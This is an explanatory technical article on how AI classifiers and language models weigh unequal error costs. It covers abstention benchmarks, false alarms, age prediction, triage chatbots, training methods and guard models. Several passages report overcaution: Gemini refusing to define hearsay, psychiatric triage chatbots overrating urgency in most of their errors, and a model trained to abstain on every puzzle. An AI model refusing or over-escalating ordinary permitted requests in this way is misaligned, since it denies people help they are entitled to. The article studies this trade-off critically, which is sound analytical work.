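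Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with their reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and with an instruction to refuse if unsure. The overall score, UtilityAUC, ranks a model's responses by confidence, replaces all but the top ones with refusals, and averages the resulting utility over every possible cut. The worst possible system scores 0 and the best scores 1. In the main comparison, the ranking had just two levels, answered and refused. The published accuracies and answer rates are enough to work out how often each model made each kind of mistake, in rounded percentages:

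| Model | Answerable: right / wrong / refused | Refusal required: refused / answered | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (highest) | 62 / 16 / 23 | 92 / 8 | 0.823 |
| GPT-5 | 61 / 25 / 14 | 80 / 20 | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75 / 22 / 3 | 62 / 38 | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (lowest) | 60 / 31 / 9 | 59 / 41 | 0.635 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered far more questions correctly than GPT-5 but scored slightly lower, by only 0.005. On the answerable half of the questions, it also made fewer errors and fewer needless refusals. It fell behind because it answered nearly twice as many of the questions it should have refused. Its lower score therefore reflects a failure to recognize unanswerable questions more than a disregard for heavily penalized errors. Reasoning made this weakness worse in some models. With reasoning on, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 raised its accuracy on answerable questions from 60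 to 74 percent, but its refusal rate on unanswerable questions fell from 82 to 58 percent, and its score fell from 0.748 to 0.691.

Lei and colleagues sorted the answerable questions by field and found that Sol's and Gemini 3.6 Flash's tendencies to refuse each stayed roughly the same as the average error cost rose. Gemini's caution helped it in fields with high error costs but lost it correct answers in fields with low ones. It refused to define hearsay and to say what kind of drink two cocktails were, even though the text it was given called both of them cocktails. A model with a fixed level of caution can win on this benchmark without responding to the stakes at all.

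### How far to trust costs set by models

Seven language models supplied the costs in UtilityBench, and six of them also took the test. Judging did not obviously help their scores, since the four highest went to models from Google and Anthropic, neither of which supplied a judge. The costs also have some human support. When 25 graduate students judged 1,500 of the questions, their ranking correlated with the models' at 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement), and the agreement held among questions from the same source.

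That check covers only the order of the costs, but the answer rule needs their size. A Bradley–Terry score reflects how consistently judges call one error worse than another. If nearly all of them think error A is slightly worse than error B, the formula gives A a cost many times that of B. Lei and colleagues also chose the anchor, setting the median cost at 2 because people tend to weigh money lost about twice as heavily as money gained. That finding has little bearing on the harm from a wrong drug dose. With an anchor of 4 and the same C, the threshold for the median question would be 40 percent instead of zero.

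Some of the individual costs also look wrong. One question names two people who approached a man in a bar and asks which of them was a prostitute, without giving any evidence. An error there has a cost of 4.41, less than the 4.77 for a wrong definition of hearsay. Many people would consider the false accusation much worse. The judges had to imagine an adult relying on the answer, which may have drawn their attention away from the person it names.

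The evaluator chooses the cost ratio, C. The ranking of the 20 models barely changes for values of C between 0.5 and 4, but it shifts noticeably at 8 and substantially from 16 upward, with Sol rising and the more cautious Gemini 3.5 Flash falling. Model judges seem good enough to sort errors into bands of severity, which people could then assign weights to, but they are a poor basis for setting a threshold directly.

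### The price of caution when harm is rare

A reasonable ratio can still produce a surprising number of false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items (1 percent) are harmful. Assume also that the scores are calibrated, that the evidence follows one bell curve for harmful items and another of equal width for harmless ones, and that sensitivity (d′) is 2, as for the even-handed classifier above.

Before the classifier looks at an item, the odds of harm are 1 to 99. The 4.8 percent threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 20, so the classifier flags an item only if the evidence favours harm by at least 99/20, or about five to one. On these assumptions, 58 percent of harmful items and 3.6 percent of harmless ones meet this requirement. The classifier catches 58 harmful items and flags 356 harmless ones, about six for each harmful one caught. The table compares this threshold with others.

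| Threshold | Harmful items caught | False alarms | False alarms per catch | Total error cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 1,810 |
| 4.8% (1/21) | 58 | 356 | 6 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 84 | 1,571 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 0.25% (1/401) | 96 | 3,776 | 40 | 3,870 |
| Allow everything | 0 | 0 | – | 2,000 |

At these costs, the best this classifier can do still leaves six of every seven flags wrong. Lowering the threshold to 1 percent "to be safe" catches 26 more harmful items but adds 1,215 false alarms, about 46 for each extra item caught, and wipes out nearly all the savings from screening. The last threshold, which results from counting the cost ratio twice, catches almost all the harmful items, but its total error cost is nearly twice that of having no classifier.

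The number of false alarms per catch depends heavily on the classifier's sensitivity (d′). At the 4.8 percent threshold, a classifier with a d′ of 1 catches only 14 harmful items and raises 13 false alarms for each, while one with a d′ of 3 catches 83 and raises 2.5 for each. If the scores are calibrated, there can't be more than 20 false alarms per catch, because every flagged item has at least a 1 in 21 chance of being harmful. An operator who counts 30 or 40 at this threshold has badly calibrated scores, whatever the base rate.

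The calculation also assumes that the thousandth false alarm costs as much as the first. If reviewers start to dismiss flags because most are wrong, or users stop listening to warnings, false alarms begin to cause misses, and caution costs more than the table shows.

### ChatGPT's default for users of unknown age

OpenAI estimates which ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as when they are active, how old the account is and the age they give. It promised in *Building towards age prediction* to use the under-18 version whenever it was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information, and repeated the rule in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) when the system launched in January. Since August, it has automatically placed anyone it estimates to be a minor in a version called ChatGPT for Teens (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). None of these documents gives a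 threshold or a cost ratio.

An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager loses some content and features, but can restore them by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that Persona deletes these within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them. This appeal is a good reason to lean toward the teen version, because it limits the harm of a false alarm. But TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults stuck in the teen version who saw the verification itself as an invasion of privacy.

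The help page says the predictions are imperfect but gives no error rates. The only figure for misses is second-hand. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that roughly 12 percent of minors were at times classed as adults. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million people. No comparable figure exists for adults wrongly classed as minors. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so each percentage point of such errors would affect about nine million adults.

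Testing casts some doubt on how well the declared default prevents misses. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, describes tests conducted over many days on accounts registered to adults. The accounts never switched to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. A few test accounts can't establish a rate, and their activity may not have resembled a real teenager's. Still, "when unsure, assume under 18" doesn't protect teenagers whom the system confidently classifies as adults, and the rule alone doesn't specify how much doubt is enough to trigger it.

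The same testers found that the teen version missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. Such misses also raise the threshold, because a correct flag is worth less when it prevents only part of the harm. If flagging prevented only three quarters of a harm of 20, the break-even threshold in the running example would rise from 4.8 to 6.25 percent.

### Triage by health chatbots

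When someone describes symptoms to a chatbot, its advice on how soon to see a doctor is a kind of classification. Advising too little urgency is a miss, and advising too much is a false alarm. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, measured both errors on 112 invented psychiatric cases, divided equally among four levels of urgency. The chatbots underrated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5 percent), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. They overrated 54 percent of routine cases, 80 percent of cases that needed an assessment within a week, and 48 percent of cases that needed one within two days. Overall, 763 of the 786 errors were too cautious.

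Some of this caution improved safety, since the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to exaggerate urgency more. But some of it didn't help catch emergencies. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency about equally well and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. When the researchers shifted those lines for each chatbot, accuracy improved and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies. They tested the new lines on reworded versions of the same cases, so the gain may not carry over fully to new patients. The middle levels are also hard to label, and two clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63 percent of the time on average.

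Nobody appears to have chosen this trade-off. Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that it comes from training data full of stories of mental decline, or from safety training at a time of heavy press attention to chatbots and mental health. Developers have reason to fear a missed emergency, which can lead to a news story or a lawsuit. The burden of a needless visit falls on the patient, who loses time and perhaps money, and on the people waiting behind them in the emergency department. A quarter of the test cases were emergencies. The share among ordinary users must be far lower, so the ratio of needless alarms to emergencies caught must be correspondingly higher.

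Health chatbots don't always err toward caution. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, underrated the urgency of 51.6 percent of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) traced that figure to four case descriptions, each in 16 variants. Of the 33 answers counted as misses, 28 concerned asthma. A clinician who audited the replication did not agree that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department immediately.

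When the researchers gave the same four cases to six general-purpose models, the miss rate ranged from 17 to 50 percent depending on how the models had to answer. In every free-text miss, the model recommended seeing a doctor the same day, often with instructions to go straight to the emergency department if some further sign appeared. Across all 60 cases in the set, free-text answers were judged not urgent enough 137 times and too urgent 170 times, a much smaller imbalance than the 33 to 1 in the psychiatric test. The 51.6 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT Health is reckless, and the two studies together are weak evidence that AI medical advice leans consistently toward either too much or too little urgency.

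### Platforms and developers that lean away from restriction

In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that its automated systems would need much higher confidence before removing a post, and that it would wait for a user report before acting on less severe violations. It estimated that one or two in every ten removals the previous month had been mistakes. That is an average over all removals, so those near the old threshold must have been wrong more often. Even so, Meta's error rate was never close to that of the running example, in which most flags are false alarms. A removal silences the post's author, which does more harm than a flag that only sends an item for review.

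The change shifted harm from people whose posts Meta wrongly removes to people whom harmful posts reach. Meta kept proactive scanning for the most serious categories, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, so in effect it uses several cost ratios. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while bullying and violent content on Facebook had risen slightly. A higher threshold would be expected to produce these rises, although other things changed in the same months.

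Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, treats refusal as having downsides, not as automatically safe. The January 2026 version asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the best policy for the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse the answer. Claude can fulfil others even if most senders mean harm, because the harm is small or the benefit to the rest is large.

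These examples imply cost ratios. Declining when one requester in a thousand would misuse the help makes sense if wrongly helping is at least 999 times as bad as wrongly refusing, and helping a mostly ill-intentioned group makes sense only if the ratio is below 1. Between those extremes the constitution leaves the ratio to Claude's judgement, so outsiders have no stated figure to check a particular refusal against. Someone Claude wrongly refuses has nothing like the selfie check to reverse the decision, and when Claude wrongly helps someone who then harms a third party, that third party had no part in the conversation.

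## How can unequal costs be trained into a model?

A developer can apply a chosen cost ratio to the cut-off, the training data, or the training objective. The cut-off is usually the best place for classifiers that produce a trustworthy score. Language models often answer without giving a usable score, so some researchers have put the error costs into the reward instead.

### Moving the threshold, weighting and resampling

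The most direct method is to train the classifier as usual and then lower the threshold for flagging an item from 0.5 to 1/21. Alternatively, the developer can keep the threshold at 0.5 and make each harmful example count 20 times as much in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Resampling has the same aim as this weighting, but it changes how many examples of each kind the model sees.

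Elkan proved how large that change has to be. If a learning method uses the threshold p₀ and the developer wants the threshold p*, the developer should multiply the number of harmless training examples by

[p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀].

With p₀ = 0.5 and p* = 1/21, this comes to 1/20, so the developer keeps every harmful example and one in 20 harmless examples. If 100 of 10,000 training items are harmful, 100 harmful and 495 harmless items remain.

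For example, if 21 items look identical to the classifier and one is harmful, the probability of harm is 1/21. Resampling leaves one harmful and one harmless item, which raises the probability to 50 percent, the usual threshold. The developer has to delete harmless items at random, because if the most innocent-looking ones are deleted first, the rest no longer represent harmless items in general and the theorem doesn't apply.

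| Method | Change to training | Threshold | If the cost ratio changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | None | 1/21 | Change one number |
| Weight | Harmful examples count 20 times | 0.5 | Retrain |
| Resample | Keep one harmless example in 20 | 0.5 | Retrain |

Resampling here discards 9,405 items. Copying each harmful example 20 times would keep them, but Ling and Sheng report that duplicates cause overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. One remedy they describe is to draw several samples without duplicates, with each item's chance of inclusion proportional to its error cost, and combine the models trained on them.

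Weighting and resampling also change what the score means. After either, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of 4.8 percent. To recover the real probability, an operator must divide the score's odds by 20, so a score of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) becomes odds of 1 to 5, or about 17 percent. Anyone who wants to refer items with a real probability between 2.5 and 50 percent to a human needs this conversion.

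Elkan proved the theorem but recommends training on the data as they are and moving the threshold, because resampling barely changes what some common methods learn. A naive Bayes classifier models each class separately, so a new balance changes only its estimate of how common each class is. A decision tree sorts items through a series of questions, and these stay nearly the same whatever the balance.

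### When a moved threshold falls short

Whether moving the decision threshold is enough depends on how flexible the model is. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved that moving the threshold is asymptotically optimal if some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true probabilities. As the training data grow, the classifier's expected cost approaches the lowest possible for every cost ratio, without retraining. If no setting reproduces the true probabilities, the best parameters depend on the cost ratio, and moving the threshold can remain suboptimal however much data there is.

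In one example, two clouds of points overlap, one stretched horizontally and the other vertically, and the classifier can only draw a straight line between them. The true boundary is curved, so any line misclassifies some points, and the best line depends on how costly each kind of mistake is. As the cost ratio goes from one extreme to the other, the best line turns through about 90 degrees. Moving the threshold can't make this adjustment because it shifts the line without turning it.

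Weighting training examples by the cost of getting them wrong can change the angle of the decision boundary. In a test on 1,000 past loans from a German bank, where the stakes varied by applicant, profit per applicant averaged 3.0 Deutsche Marks with a moved threshold and 19.8 with weighting. The standard errors were 18.1 and 14.7 respectively, so the size of the gain is very uncertain, although a paired test favoured weighting (p < 0.01).

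The gains in the other tests were often small. With ten training points, no method could reliably find the right line, and with very many points, the moved threshold came close to the best line's cost anyway. Dmochowski and colleagues also warn that large weights make a model depend on a few costly examples. For this purpose, a developer with 100 harmful items and 9,900 harmless ones effectively has closer to 100 examples than 10,000.

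Weighting also helps when costs differ between items and are unavailable when the classifier runs. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes weighting each training example by its cost, or sampling high-cost examples more often, while leaving the threshold at 0.5.

### Why weights fade in large neural networks

A large neural network is far more flexible than a linear model and can often fit every training example, so it doesn't have to trade errors on harmful examples against errors on harmless ones. Weighting some errors more heavily then has little effect, because counting an error 20 times as much makes no difference if the model no longer makes it.

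In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that the effect of class weights can fade during training. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, networks with heavier weights on dogs labelled more images as dogs, but this effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Models with different weights agreed on about 82 percent of test images, compared with 78 percent for models that differed only in their random starting point, so the weights seemed to matter no more than the starting point. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases.

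The explanation comes from simpler networks, where theorists have shown that long training pushes the boundary toward the widest possible gap between the classes. That boundary depends only on where the examples lie, so weighting or copying them doesn't move it, though deleting some can. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out the mathematics for deep networks. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading when the experiment was repeated on the same image collection.

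In both experiments, L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, preserved some of the effect. But the strength of the lean then depends on the size of that penalty as well as on the cost ratio, and nobody has a rule for setting the two together. Stopping training early has the same drawback. A language model fine-tuned for only a few passes may keep its lean, but a developer who set a cost ratio of 20 to 1 can't assume that the model learned that ratio. The choice isn't simple even when only the last layer of a network is retrained. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) finds that the right weight depends on the effective dimension of the network's internal data.

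Weights can also make a model worse. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, supposing that a missed case was 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They trained one version with 99-to-1 weights and another without weights, then adjusted the second version's predictions after training. The second version did better even on the weighted loss, in every run and at every stage of training. A test on ordinary images with a different type of network gave the same result.

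Autor and colleagues argue that the weights give the right incentive for choosing a verdict but weaken the incentive to learn. With a weight of 99, the best output is 98.5 percent for an X-ray with a 40 percent chance of pneumonia and 99.3 percent for one with a 60 percent chance. Learning to tell those two X-rays apart hardly changes the output, so training rewards it little.

The results of two applications agree with the theory, though they aren't conclusive. The case for weights was strongest for simple models that could not represent the true probabilities. For a large network, it makes more sense to train for accurate probabilities, calibrate them on fresh data and use the cost ratio to set the threshold.

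### Capping one error when nobody can agree on a ratio

People who can't agree on a cost ratio may still agree on a limit, for example that the classifier should flag no more than 1 percent of harmless items. Neyman–Pearson classification caps one error rate and minimizes the other. A 1933 result on hypothesis tests by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson implies that the best rule still uses a threshold. It flags an item when the evidence is sufficiently more probable for a harmful item than for a harmless one, and the cap determines how much more probable it must be.

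An operator scores a set of harmless items that the model has not seen and picks the lowest threshold that respects the cap. The operator has to leave a margin for sampling error, because a threshold that flags exactly 1 percent of the sample will flag more than 1 percent of all harmless items about half the time. If the operator sets the threshold at the highest score in the sample, they need at least 299 items to be 95 percent sure of respecting a 1 percent cap, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5 percent.

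Setting a cap avoids having to agree on a cost ratio, but the cap still implies one. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 items, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier with a sensitivity (d′) of 2. The last column gives the cost ratio that would have led to the same threshold.

| Rule | Harmful items caught | False alarms | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at most 1% of harmless items | 37 | 99 | 7 |
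| Use a cost ratio of 20 | 58 | 356 | 20 |
| Miss at most 5% of harmful items | 95 | 3,577 | 360 |

One cap treats a miss as 7 times as bad as a false alarm and the other as 360 times as bad, though both sound moderate. The implied ratio also changes with the mix of items. If the share of harmful items rose from 1 to 10 percent, the 1 percent cap on false alarms would imply a ratio of about 0.6, as if false alarms were worse than misses. A cap suits a hard constraint, such as the number of flags that reviewers can handle. When a cap stands in for a judgement about harm, whoever sets it should calculate the implied ratio and check that they would defend it.

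### Guard models whose scores leave no room to move

Moving a threshold or using a cap requires scores that spread out between 0 and 1, which some recent classifiers don't produce. Guard models screen what users send to a chatbot and what it replies. Some give a verdict immediately, while others write out their reasoning first. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, July 2026) compared a reasoning guard, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, with ResponseGuard, a smaller label-only guard that Na built.

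ResponseGuard and the reasoning guard were about equally good at spotting harmful replies, scoring 77.3 and 76.6 on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. The reasoning guard did better on harmful requests, scoring 78.7 against 75.9, mostly because of images.

The two guards' scores differed far more than their verdicts. ResponseGuard's scores had a calibration error of 4.3 percent, which a simple correction reduced to 1.5 percent. The reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1 in 99.8 percent of cases. When Na capped false alarms at 1 percent of harmless items, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it caught.

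Saturated scores cause this loss because many items tie at the same score. Suppose a guard gives a score of 1 to most harmful items and to 5 percent of harmless ones. Any threshold below 1 flags all of that 5 percent, and a threshold above 1 flags nothing. No threshold brings the false positive rate close to 1 percent without missing nearly all the harmful items. A cost ratio of 20 is just as hard to apply, because moving the threshold from 0.5 to 1/21 changes almost no verdicts.

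The written reasoning probably causes the saturation. It already supports one verdict by the time the guard gives its answer, so the next word is nearly certain. Running the guard several times and counting votes does little to restore a graded score, because resampling the reasoning changed only 2.5 percent of verdicts on text and 7.8 percent on images.

Na tested only one reasoning guard, and the two guards differ in their underlying models and training as well as in whether they reason. The paper gives no recall figure for ResponseGuard at the 1 percent limit, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the reasoning guard's scores are unusable there than of any particular advantage for ResponseGuard. An operator can easily check for this problem by plotting a guard's scores before relying on a threshold.

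### Rewarding right answers, abstention and errors differently

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. On problems with checkable solutions, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing, as most benchmark scoring does. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, instead used the penalty scoring described earlier (+1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong one). Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). They turned to training because penalties stated in a prompt barely changed leading models' behavior.

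They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The copies had almost the same training apart from the penalty:

| Penalty λ | Confidence needed | Result on the puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | About 15% wrong, almost no abstention |
| 1, 2 or 5 | 50%, 67% or 83% | Under 2% wrong; abstained on roughly 5–10% of easy and 60–95% of hard puzzles |
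| 10 | 91% | Under 1% wrong |
| 20 | 95% | Abstained on everything |

The difference between easy and hard puzzles shows that the models abstained selectively. The model with a penalty of 10 nearly failed to learn to do this. About 80 steps into training, it was abstaining on 97 percent of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 that rate had fallen to 10 percent.

The model trained with a penalty of 20 never recovered from abstaining on every puzzle, though this was not the best policy available. Mohamadi and colleagues also scored the other models with a penalty of 20, and the one trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, compared with 0 for constant abstention. A likely explanation is that a model early in training is right far less than 95 percent of the time, so answering loses points on average and abstaining scores better. Once the model always abstains, all its attempts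 earn the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. A developer who wants a cost ratio of 20 may therefore do better to train with a lower penalty or to raise the penalty gradually, although the paper did not test a gradual increase.

The method also worked on harder material. With Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 6.25 percent and right answers by only one percentage point. Raising it from 1 to 10 cut wrong answers by another 3.5 points but right answers by about 25. That gives up about seven right answers for each error avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

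An operator can undo a model's trained lean toward abstaining by asking the same question again, because the output is partly random and a model that abstained once may answer the next time. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the λ = 1 puzzle model up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer, right answers rose from 77.5 to 92.5 percent, wrong answers rose from about 3 to 7 percent, and abstentions fell from 19.5 to 0.5 percent. Adding 15 percentage points of right answers and about 4 of wrong ones is a net gain at a penalty of 1, but a net loss at a penalty of 4 or more. A product that automatically retries after "I don't know" therefore changes its cost ratio, perhaps without anyone having decided to.

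### Training the answerer or a separate checker

The evidence on factual questions is less encouraging. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared two ways of getting Qwen3-14B to abstain. The first trained the answering model with reinforcement learning, in four variants with three runs each. The second left that model unchanged and trained a separate selector to judge whether a proposed answer was right. Ordinary code then showed the answer only if the selector's calibrated probability exceeded the required threshold.

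The table gives the results on 2,000 trivia questions, averaged over thresholds of 65 and 85 percent. Under their scoring, constant abstention earns zero.

| Method | Average score | Questions answered | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed error cost | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, error cost matched to the threshold | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% |
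| Original model's own calibrated confidence | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Learned selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Reinforcement learning scored much higher than the original model's direct answers, but calibrating that model's confidence and applying a threshold scored higher still. The selector scored highest, and its three training runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs. The selector follows a more elaborate version of the classical advice to improve the probability first and apply the cost ratio afterwards. On a second set of questions, however, even the selector scored lower than abstaining on every question.

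This test of reinforcement learning was small, with 504 training questions per run, and the benefit of matching the error cost to the threshold changed sign between runs, so it doesn't overturn the results on puzzles and mathematics. Those tasks also differ from recalling facts, which a model either remembers or doesn't, because it can check a proof or a puzzle solution as it works.

### One model for several cost ratios

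Training a separate model for each cost ratio is expensive, so both groups tried to train one model that adjusts to a ratio or threshold stated in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues picked a random penalty from 0 to 10 for each mathematics problem and told the model what it was. The model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points between separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average, did slightly better overall. The changing penalty seems to have acted largely as noise during training.

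Terven and colleagues found a similar result. Raising the stated threshold from 65 to 85 percent reduced the share of trivia questions answered by 2.0 percentage points when the training reward had matched the threshold, and by 2.2 points when the reward had not depended on it.

They identify one way the training signal about the threshold can get lost. Their method samples several responses to a question and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. At a threshold of 60 percent, a right answer earns 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. At 90 percent, they earn 0.1 and −0.9. The gap is 1 in both cases, so if none of the responses is an abstention, the comparison is the same at either threshold and the model learns nothing about it. The model gets information about the cost of errors only when the sample mixes answers and abstentions, which seldom happens if it rarely abstains. It is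 unknown whether this caused the weak results.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) had more success with a different kind of caution, which concerns rare, very harmful outputs rather than two types of classification error. The method optimises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst fraction α of a model's responses. Suppose one model receives a reward of 1 on nine responses and −8 on the tenth, while another receives 0 on all ten. The first has the higher average, 0.1 against 0, but its worst tenth averages −8. Training with α = 0.1 therefore favours the second model, while α = 1, which covers all responses, favours the first.

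Earlier methods fixed α before training. Liu and colleagues trained one model at five levels of α and let the user choose the level afterwards. Using α to adjust some of the model's internal parameters gave better control than putting it in the prompt, and added only about 1 percent more parameters. Conveying the penalty through the prompt may therefore explain part of the weakness in the other two studies, though the tasks are too different to be sure.

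In the main experiments, which used a very small model with 70 million parameters, the adjustable model nearly matched models trained separately for each level, even at levels it had not seen in training. On a safety task where higher scores mean less harmful text, it scored 8.54 at α = 0.2 and 9.19 at α = 0.8. A model trained only for the worst tenth scored 8.48 and 9.14 at the same levels, and these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On that task, an operator would therefore have lost almost nothing by always using the most cautious setting.

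## When should a classifier decline to decide?

Letting a classifier refer items to a human at a cost of 0.5 helps only if it refers the ones it is most likely to get wrong. If it chose at random, most of the verdicts it gave up would have been correct. The standard approach, called selective prediction, is to rank the items by the classifier's confidence, let it decide the top share, and leave the rest undecided.

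### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Each confidence cut-off gives one pair of values, and plotting the pairs gives a risk–coverage curve. Suppose a classifier judges ten items, and its fourth, eighth and ninth most confident verdicts are wrong.

| Items decided | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Risk with a perfect ranking |
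|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 3 | 33% | 22% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |

A perfect ranking would put the three errors last. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this ideal as a benchmark. With such a ranking, a classifier with overall accuracy a could decide a share a of the cases without error, and at any higher coverage c its selective risk would be 1 − a/c. The classifier in the table falls short mostly because of one confident error. That error also makes the curve uneven, so cutting coverage from 70 to 40 percent raises the risk from 14 to 25 percent.

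The risk–coverage curve counts all errors equally, so it can mislead when their costs differ. Suppose a classifier refers undecided items to a human at a cost of 0.5 each, and one of its three errors is a miss while the other two are false alarms. The curve is the same whichever error is the miss, but the best policy can change. If the miss is on the fourth-ranked item, total cost is lowest, at 3.5, when the classifier decides three items and refers seven. If it is on the eighth, total cost is lowest, at 2.5, when the classifier decides seven and refers three.

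When error costs are unequal, a classifier should rank its verdicts for referral by expected cost rather than by confidence. Suppose that allowing one item with 96 percent confidence has an expected cost of 0.8, while flagging another with 60 percent confidence has an expected cost of 0.4. The classifier should refer the first item and decide the second, even though it is more confident about the first.

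*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) illustrates the trade-off. Eleven models listed the information they needed to answer a question, rated their confidence in each piece, and answered only if the average rating was at least 0.9. They answered 87.6 percent of 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, wrong answers fell from 13.1 to 8.9 percent of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 86.9 to about 78.6 percent. The models gave up about two right answers for each error they avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 made little difference, raising the share of questions answered by less than one percentage point.

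### Cut-offs with a guaranteed error rate

Suppose an operator wants at most 5 percent of the decided cases to be wrong. Choosing the loosest uncertainty cut-off that meets this limit on a labelled sample is risky, because some cut-offs will meet it by luck. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a safer procedure. The operator runs the model on questions with known answers and records whether each response was right and its uncertainty score. For each candidate cut-off, the operator counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, then calculates an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate reasonably compatible with those counts. The operator then picks the loosest cut-off whose bound is within the limit.

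Suppose the operator compares two cut-offs and allows a 5 percent chance that the procedure fails. Testing more cut-offs makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the operator allots half of the 5 percent to each and uses a 97.5 percent upper bound on its error rate. The stricter cut-off accepts 200 answers, 3 of them wrong. Its observed error rate is 1.5 percent and its bound is 4.3 percent, so it passes. The looser one accepts 300 answers, 10 of them wrong. Its observed rate of 3.3 percent is within the limit, but its bound is 6.0 percent, so it fails.

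These figures use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for counts of this kind. With a single candidate cut-off and a 95 percent bound, certifying a 5 percent error limit requires 59 accepted answers without an error. Hoeffding's bound, a simpler formula that Dong and Shinnou also tested, would require 600.

The procedure has at least the chosen probability of either returning a cut-off whose true error rate is within the limit or returning none. This guarantee doesn't need calibrated uncertainty scores, but it does require exchangeability, which means the labelled and future cases come from the same source in the same way, so their order carries no information. The guarantee can therefore fail when the population changes.

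A strict limit may be impossible to meet, or may let the model answer only a few questions. Dong and Shinnou tried a 5 percent limit on trivia questions with the exact bound. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that was wrong 8.8 percent of the time could answer 62 percent of the questions. For a 3-billion-parameter version, wrong 16.3 percent of the time, the procedure found no valid cut-off in 34 of 100 random splits of the data. In the other splits, the model answered only 24 percent of the questions.

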